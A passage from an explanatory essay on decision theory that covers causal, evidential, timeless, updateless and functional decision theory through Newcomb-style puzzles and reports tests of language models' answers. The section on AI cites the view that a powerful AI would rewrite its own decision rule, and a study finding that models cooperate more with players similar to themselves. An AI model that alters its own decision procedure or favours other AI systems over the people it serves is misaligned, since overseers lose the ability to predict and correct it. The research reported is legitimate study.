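A causal theorist can say that a traveller who cares about her reputation will pay anyway, so that people trust her in future. Yudkowsky agrees that CDT allows this and works well if people judge us only by what we have already done. But the driver may also judge her by a blush or a change in her voice. Reputation may also not help much when everyone knows how many encounters are left. Suppose a causal agent will play Newcomb's problem five times. In the last round it has no reputation to protect, so it takes both boxes, and the predictor knows this. Taking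 one box in the fourth round therefore gains it nothing, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round.

In the hitchhiker's problem, the outcome depends on more than the choice, because some people blush more than others, and some sincerely believe that they will pay and then don't. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the problem is therefore not strictly decision-determined. This makes it good evidence that other people respond to our dispositions, but a poorer test of who reasons best than Newcomb's problem is.

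Yudkowsky also claims that even a very weak influence causes trouble for CDT. If other people's treatment of us depends on our dispositions to a degree of 0.0001, he writes, CDT gives "quantitatively a poor answer". He recognises that the choice will often be the same, but when someone has to choose an amount, such as how much money to put into each of several plans, a small error in the calculation can slightly change the answer. In Newcomb's problem, for example, a predictor that does 0.0001 better than chance is right 50.01% of the time. One-boxers then get $500,100 on average and two-boxers get $500,900, so Gloria takes both boxes, as a causal theorist does. They differ only about the size of the advantage, which Gloria puts at $800 and the causal theorist puts at $1,000.

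With higher stakes, a weak influence can change the choice. Suppose that being the sort of person who pays raises the traveller's chance of rescue from 49.99% to 50.01%. This disposition costs her about $50 on average, since she pays $100 roughly half the time. It is worth having if she values her life at more than about $250,000.

### What this implies for AI

Soares concludes from problems like these that any sufficiently powerful intelligence built to use CDT "would self-modify to stop using causal decision theory in short order". If the four conditions hold, a designer should indeed not expect an AI built to follow CDT to keep following it. The designer also should not count on the AI to repair itself fully, because a causal agent has no reason to one-box with anyone who predicted its behaviour before the rewrite. But the argument concerns an agent that explicitly calculates the causal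 effects of its acts, including changing its own rule. Nobody programs CDT into a language model, whose answers to decision problems come from training and may not follow any single theory.

Researchers have therefore tested what language models say about these problems. Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions in December 2024. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, a blog post from early 2026, summarises their finding that models that scored better on decision theory and on general tests of ability were more likely to take one box.

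The current test, DTBench, has 537 multiple-choice questions. According to Epoch AI, which tracks the results, 407 have objectively correct answers and the other 130 ask about attitudes, such as whether to take one box. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the 407 correctly, where guessing would score 40%. This score shows that the model can work out what follows from a decision theory, but it doesn't show whether the model acts on one.

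*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gives an example of a question about ability. Alice is about to play the version of Newcomb's problem in which she can see into both boxes, and the model must say whether she should buy and wear a sleep mask. If Alice follows EDT, she should, as a form of precommitment. Without the mask, she would take the extra $1,000 once she saw a full box, and the predictor would foresee this and leave the box empty. If she can't see, she will take one box and find the million.

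In the early-2026 blog post, seven models gave their own answers, and all of them took one box. Four were American (ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4) and three Chinese (DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-Max). Its author then reduced the million to $1,001, and only DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two boxes. DeepSeek assumed that the predictor was 99% accurate and calculated that one box was worth about $991 and both about $1,010. EDT recommends switching on those figures, and so would Gloria. Grok reached nearly the same figures and still took one box, which suggests that it was not choosing by expected value.

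The post also reports the models' answers about the gene that causes both smoking and cancer. Qwen declined to answer, and the other six said they would smoke, though Kimi was not confident. Yudkowsky wanted a single theory that recommends both taking one box and smoking. But the test was informal and used few prompts, and the models may have been repeating what people write online about these puzzles.

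How models play games may be better evidence of their decision theory than what they say about Newcomb's problem. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* found that signals of similarity to the other player can induce language models to cooperate. One of its measures of similarity is how often two models give the same answers to Newcomb-like questions, where random answers would match about 34% of the time. A selfish causal agent in Soares's token trade would keep its token no matter how similar the other player was. A model that cooperates with similar players might be reasoning that they will choose as it does, or it might care more about players like itself, in which case it could cooperate while following CDT.

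## How Timeless Decision Theory reaches one-boxing

Gloria always chooses as the most successful type of chooser would, but an agent cannot use that description to work out its choice from its beliefs. TDT is Yudkowsky's attempt at a method for doing so. Like a causal theorist, a TDT agent compares what would follow from each option. But while the causal theorist imagines a different physical act, the TDT agent imagines a different result of the calculation that produces the act, wherever that calculation takes place.

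### Two calculators

Yudkowsky begins with an example in which two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, are about to compute 678 × 987 at the same moment. You have inspected both, transistor by transistor, and know that they work, but you have not done the multiplication yourself. A reliable source tells you that the result is either 669,186 or 669,168, so you give each answer a 50% chance. You are also sure that the two screens will agree, although no signal could pass between them in time.

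Ordinary causal diagrams, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed, cannot represent this. Each variable is a node, and an arrow runs from each cause to its effects. If two variables do not affect each other, they should become independent once you know everything about their causes. Here you know the full physical state of both calculators, so the diagram treats their screens like two separate coin tosses. It gives a 25% chance that Mongolia shows 669,186 while Neptune shows 669,168. A ticket paying $100 for that combination would then be worth $25, but Yudkowsky points out that you would not pay ten cents for it.

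He therefore adds a node for the answer to 678 × 987, with an arrow to each screen. Your uncertainty about this node is about what follows from things you already know, not about the state of any object. Someone who could see every consequence of her beliefs would not need the node. It means only that if you learned the answer, from a third calculator or with pencil and paper, you would know what both screens show. Yudkowsky is not claiming that numbers physically act on calculators.

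The node must represent a computation, meaning a fully specified calculation with one fixed output. "Multiply by 987" is only an algorithm, because its output depends on the input.

### Andy and his copy

Andy is a person whose mind runs on a computer, so other people can copy it exactly. He arrives at 7 a.m. to play Newcomb's problem. The predictor copies him and his surroundings, runs the copy, and puts the million in box B if the copy takes only that box. At 8 a.m. Andy hears a recorded message that the predictor has already acted, the same message the copy heard.

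Nothing Andy does at 8 a.m. can affect the contents of box B, so the causal theorist's argument still applies. But Andy and his copy are now like the two calculators. An observer who had examined Andy completely at 7 a.m. might not know what he would choose, but would know that he and the copy would choose the same. Her diagram therefore needs a node for the output of Andy's decision computation, with one arrow to the copy's choice and another to Andy's. A third arrow runs from the copy's choice to the contents of box B. Yudkowsky calls this a timeless decision diagram and thinks Andy should use the same one to reason about himself.

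The diagram only supplies probabilities. TDT adds a rule for acting on them, which *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* gives as "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement". In practice, the agent does the following:

1. Draw a diagram with a node for the output of the computation it is now running.
2. For each option, set that node to the option, work out what changes further along the arrows, and leave everything else as it was.
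3. Calculate the expected utility of each result and output the best option.

In the notation used earlier for EDT and CDT, the value of an act is:

T(a) = Σ P(s if this computation outputs a) × u(a, s)

A causal theorist sets the node for Andy's physical act, and no arrow leads from there to box B. A TDT agent sets the node one step further back, and arrows lead from that node to both the act and box B.

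| Output of the computation | What the copy does | Box B | What Andy gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | Takes only B | Full | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | Takes both | Empty | $1,000 |

Andy takes one box. So did his copy, which went through the same comparison an hour earlier.

A predictor might reach Andy's answer by a shortcut instead of running an exact copy of his computation. Yudkowsky mentions the story that Gauss, as a schoolboy, summed the numbers from 1 to 100 without adding them one at a time. If the shortcut provably gives the same answer, a single node can stand for both computations. If it is only usually right, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from Andy's computation to the prediction and attaches a probability.

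He points the arrow that way because changing how Andy decides would change the prediction, but changing the prediction would not affect Andy's decision. He calls this reasoning "somewhat ad-hoc" because causal diagrams weren't designed to handle uncertainty about related pieces of mathematics.

The 2010 paper never gives the full algorithm. Yudkowsky postpones it because he wants to add further steps, related to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's idea that a choice should still look best once you have settled on it. The paper ends with a discussion of free will.

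### Gum, soda and termites

TDT gives the same figures as EDT in Newcomb's problem, but the two theories differ in the chewing-gum case.

Yudkowsky first asks how the statistics in that case could arise. If everyone followed CDT, everyone who read the study would chew gum, and chewing would be no evidence of having the gene. So he supposes that people without the gene follow EDT and avoid gum, while people with the gene run some other computation, whose output is to chew. Louie does not know which group he belongs to. If he finds himself chewing, he should conclude that he probably has the gene. But when he imagines his computation's output being to avoid gum, he has to imagine the same output for everyone else who runs it. Carriers would then all lose the protection of gum but still have the gene. Because the gene affects which computation a person runs but the output does not affect the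 gene, Louie chews.

The same reasoning applies to Newcomb's Soda. Setting the output to "vanilla" does not change which soda a subject drank, so TDT prefers vanilla. If she notices a craving for chocolate, she may think it more likely that she drank the chocolate soda, but vanilla still pays $1,000 more. With 90% accuracy in both problems, the three theories compare as follows:

| | Newcomb's problem | Newcomb's Soda |
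|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box ($900,000 against $101,000) | Chocolate ($900,000 against $101,000) |
| CDT | Both boxes (by $1,000) | Vanilla (by $1,000) |
| TDT | One box ($900,000 against $101,000) | Vanilla (by $1,000) |

TDT therefore gives the same combination of answers as three of Yudkowsky's four friends. It also more directly answers Nozick's question about how the cases differ. A prediction, unlike a gene, depends on how the player decides.

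The gum case is a weak test, though, because Yudkowsky had to invent an odd population to make it work. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares call the smoking version "badly confused" and advise philosophers to abandon it. They prefer a blackmail case that Soares and Benja Fallenstein devised in 2015. A woman hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor knows whether it does, and may write to ask her for $1,000. He sends the letter only if either the house is sound and she will pay, or it has termites and she will not.

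If she follows EDT, she pays when the letter arrives, because paying would mean that the house has no termites. The tickle defence doesn't help, because she would pay even if she knew her own motives perfectly. But paying doesn't affect whether the house has termites. If 1% of houses have them, people who pay get the letter 99% of the time and lose $990 on average, and they have the same risk of termites as everyone else. Under both FDT and CDT, she refuses.

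### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Soares's token trade is an example of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players separately decide whether to cooperate or defect. Each gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Yudkowsky and Soares use payoffs that match Newcomb's problem. Each player gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

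Against an exact copy, a TDT agent compares $1,000,000 for the output "cooperate" with $1,000 for the output "defect", and cooperates. Yudkowsky presents this as a formal version of what the writer Douglas Hofstadter called "superrationality". Alex Altair's *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (2013) states TDT as an algorithm on causal networks and also applies it to this dilemma. Even if the players are not identical, cooperating is better when the opponent's choice depends on the same reasoning and matches the agent's with a probability above 50.05%, the same threshold as in Newcomb's problem. A TDT agent defects against someone who will defect regardless.

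Cooperating on these terms can leave TDT agents open to exploitation. A reader of the 2009 summary imagined a tournament in which mutual cooperation gives each player 5 points and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 6 and the victim 0. You submit a program to play against TDT programs, which cannot tell whether their opponent is your program or another TDT program. If you submit a CDT program, each TDT program expects 2.5 points from cooperating, since half of its possible opponents will cooperate too, and 1 point from defecting. It therefore cooperates, and your program defects and gets 6. A TDT program in your program's place would get only 5, so even a TDT agent would submit a CDT program.

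Yudkowsky replied that he had claimed success for TDT only where others respond to what an agent chooses, whereas these programs respond to how the agent's choice depends on theirs. He wondered whether TDT programs could discourage such entries by threatening to defect, but he had no theory of who gets to make the first threat.

### Imagining the impossible

Yudkowsky also objects to how CDT has an agent imagine his options. Bob, a causal theorist, watches a thousand games and notices that box B is full whenever a player takes it alone. He correctly predicts the next game from this pattern. When his own turn comes, he ignores the pattern and reasons that box B would be empty even if he took only that box. If the predictor works by simulation, Bob is imagining that the same computation gives one answer in the simulation and another in the room. This is like imagining that 678 × 987 is 669,186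 in Mongolia and 669,168 on Neptune, and Bob knows enough to see that it is impossible.

A TDT agent also imagines impossible things, because her computation has only one output and could never have produced the options she rejects. Yudkowsky accepts this, but argues that she does not yet know which options are impossible, whereas Bob can know that his imagined world is inconsistent.

The causal theorist has a good reply. Suppose some outside force, unknown to the predictor, presses the button for "only box B". Bob would leave with nothing, as he expected. He considers this the right test of what an act is worth because it separates the act from everything that usually accompanies it.

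Yudkowsky proposes a different test, in which an agent tries the other choice once out of curiosity. A TDT agent who takes both boxes gets $1,000, as she expected from her theory. Bob expects nothing from one-boxing, but if he tries it, he gets a million dollars. Bob can reply that he would have changed his forecast first, since the predictor would have foreseen his curiosity. Yudkowsky compares this reply to a physicist switching to a rival's prediction on hearing that someone is about to run the experiment.

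The outside force shows what the act does when nobody has decided on it, while Yudkowsky's test shows what happens when somebody has. He concedes that no observation could refute either theory, because they disagree only about choices that the agent doesn't make. His argument is persuasive if deliberation is about what to decide, but a causal theorist who thinks it is about which button to press can consistently reject it. The causal theorist can't reject it just because it involves imagining something impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that if the world is deterministic, causal theorists also consider acts that they could never have performed.

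### When the agent has already seen the result

TDT has a problem when the agent learns something before choosing, as Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging shows. Omega tosses a fair coin, tells you that it landed heads and asks for $100. If it had landed tails, Omega would have given you $10,000, provided it predicted that you would pay on heads. If you take the coin toss as settled, paying only loses you $100, so under TDT you refuse. But before the toss you would have wanted to be someone who pays. This makes TDT reflectively inconsistent here, which was Yudkowsky's complaint about CDT.

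The transparent version of Newcomb's problem causes the same difficulty. Once a TDT agent has seen the million, she is certain that it is there whatever her computation outputs, so she takes the extra $1,000. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli get this result in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) for a version of FDT that updates on what it sees, the closest match to TDT among the six theories they compare. Yet Yudkowsky thinks a rational person would leave the $1,000. The 2009 summary also lists Parfit's hitchhiker among the problems TDT solves, but a traveller who treats her rescue as settled likewise has no reason to pay the driver.

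Wei Dai had already proposed a solution, later known as updateless decision theory (UDT), in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai describes an AI whose decision algorithm takes everything the AI remembers and perceives as its input. The AI treats the world as a program that runs this algorithm, perhaps in several places, and works out which output for that input would give the best outcome for the whole program. In doing so, it still considers the possibilities that its observations rule out.

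In Dai's version of the mugging, the AI starts with $100 and the predictor is reliable:

- Pay on heads: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $10,100 = $5,050
- Refuse on heads: 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $100 = $100

The AI pays even though it knows that the coin landed heads. If the predictor makes mistakes equally often in both directions, paying is better whenever its accuracy is above 50.5%.

UDT later came to mean choosing a policy, which is a plan for every possible observation. This matters when copies of an agent have to coordinate. Suppose two copies, numbered 1 and 2, get a prize only if they press different buttons. They could fail if each reasons separately, but they will succeed if both follow the policy "press left if you are number 1 and right if you are number 2".

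FDT deals with observations in much the same way. An agent who sees a full box asks what her decision function should output when it receives "full box" as its input. The predictor asked the same question before filling the box. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, an agent who would take both boxes if B were empty gets these averages:

- Leave the $1,000 on seeing a full box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010
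- Take both on seeing a full box: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So she leaves the $1,000.

This policy can be expensive for an individual agent. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who will cause $1,000,000 of damage unless the victim sends $1,000, and who makes the threat only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Suppose she mistakenly threatens 0.09% of people who would refuse. People who would refuse then lose $900 on average, while people who pay always lose $1,000. Under FDT, a victim should therefore refuse even when she is holding the letter and knows that the blackmailer has misjudged her. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this result, but Schwarz, who thinks a victim in a similar case should obviously pay, would count it against the theory.

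### What would follow from a different output?

To use TDT, UDT or FDT, an agent must know what else would be different if a computation had a different output. In Andy's case, the story supplies the answer. An agent in the real world would have to work it out, and ordinary logic doesn't help, because supposing a different output creates a contradiction, from which anything follows. For example, it is unclear which other facts of arithmetic should change if 678 × 987 were 669,168.

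Philosophers call claims of this kind counterpossibles, and decision theorists often call them logical counterfactuals. Yudkowsky admitted in 2009 that he could not say in general how to draw diagrams for computations that depend on or reason about one another. Dai assumed that the AI had a "mathematical intuition subroutine" to handle the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of these counterfactuals the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT. They hope the difficulty is technical, since mathematicians reason sensibly about conjectures that may turn out to be false, and people manage to think about how others predict them.

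William MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), he imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours does not. The two calculators run different algorithms if the sign means the same thing in both countries, but they run the same algorithm in different notation if the sign has the opposite meaning abroad. The physical workings of the machine do not settle which interpretation is correct, so what an agent should do could depend on how people interpret symbols.

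MacAskill's objection to FDT also applies to TDT, which requires a way to tell when two processes share a node. Yudkowsky's treatment of the gum case shows how loose that judgement can be. He counts "Should Mary chew gum?" and "Should Norman chew gum?" as "in a sense" the same computation, because they differ only in a name. An exact copy like Andy's causes less difficulty, but most human predictors do not copy anyone, and for them TDT can use only the ad hoc arrow.

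The problem was still open in 2023, when MacDermott and colleagues wrote that nobody could yet say, even in principle, how an FDT agent would learn what it needs to know. A causal theorist can learn what an act does from a randomised experiment, but there is no comparable experiment for changing the output of a computation everywhere at once. MacDermott and colleagues suggested that a version of EDT that does not update on its observations would probably be an adequate substitute. This version needs only ordinary correlations, and it seems to disagree with FDT only in cases like the smoking problem, which many philosophers consider badly defined.
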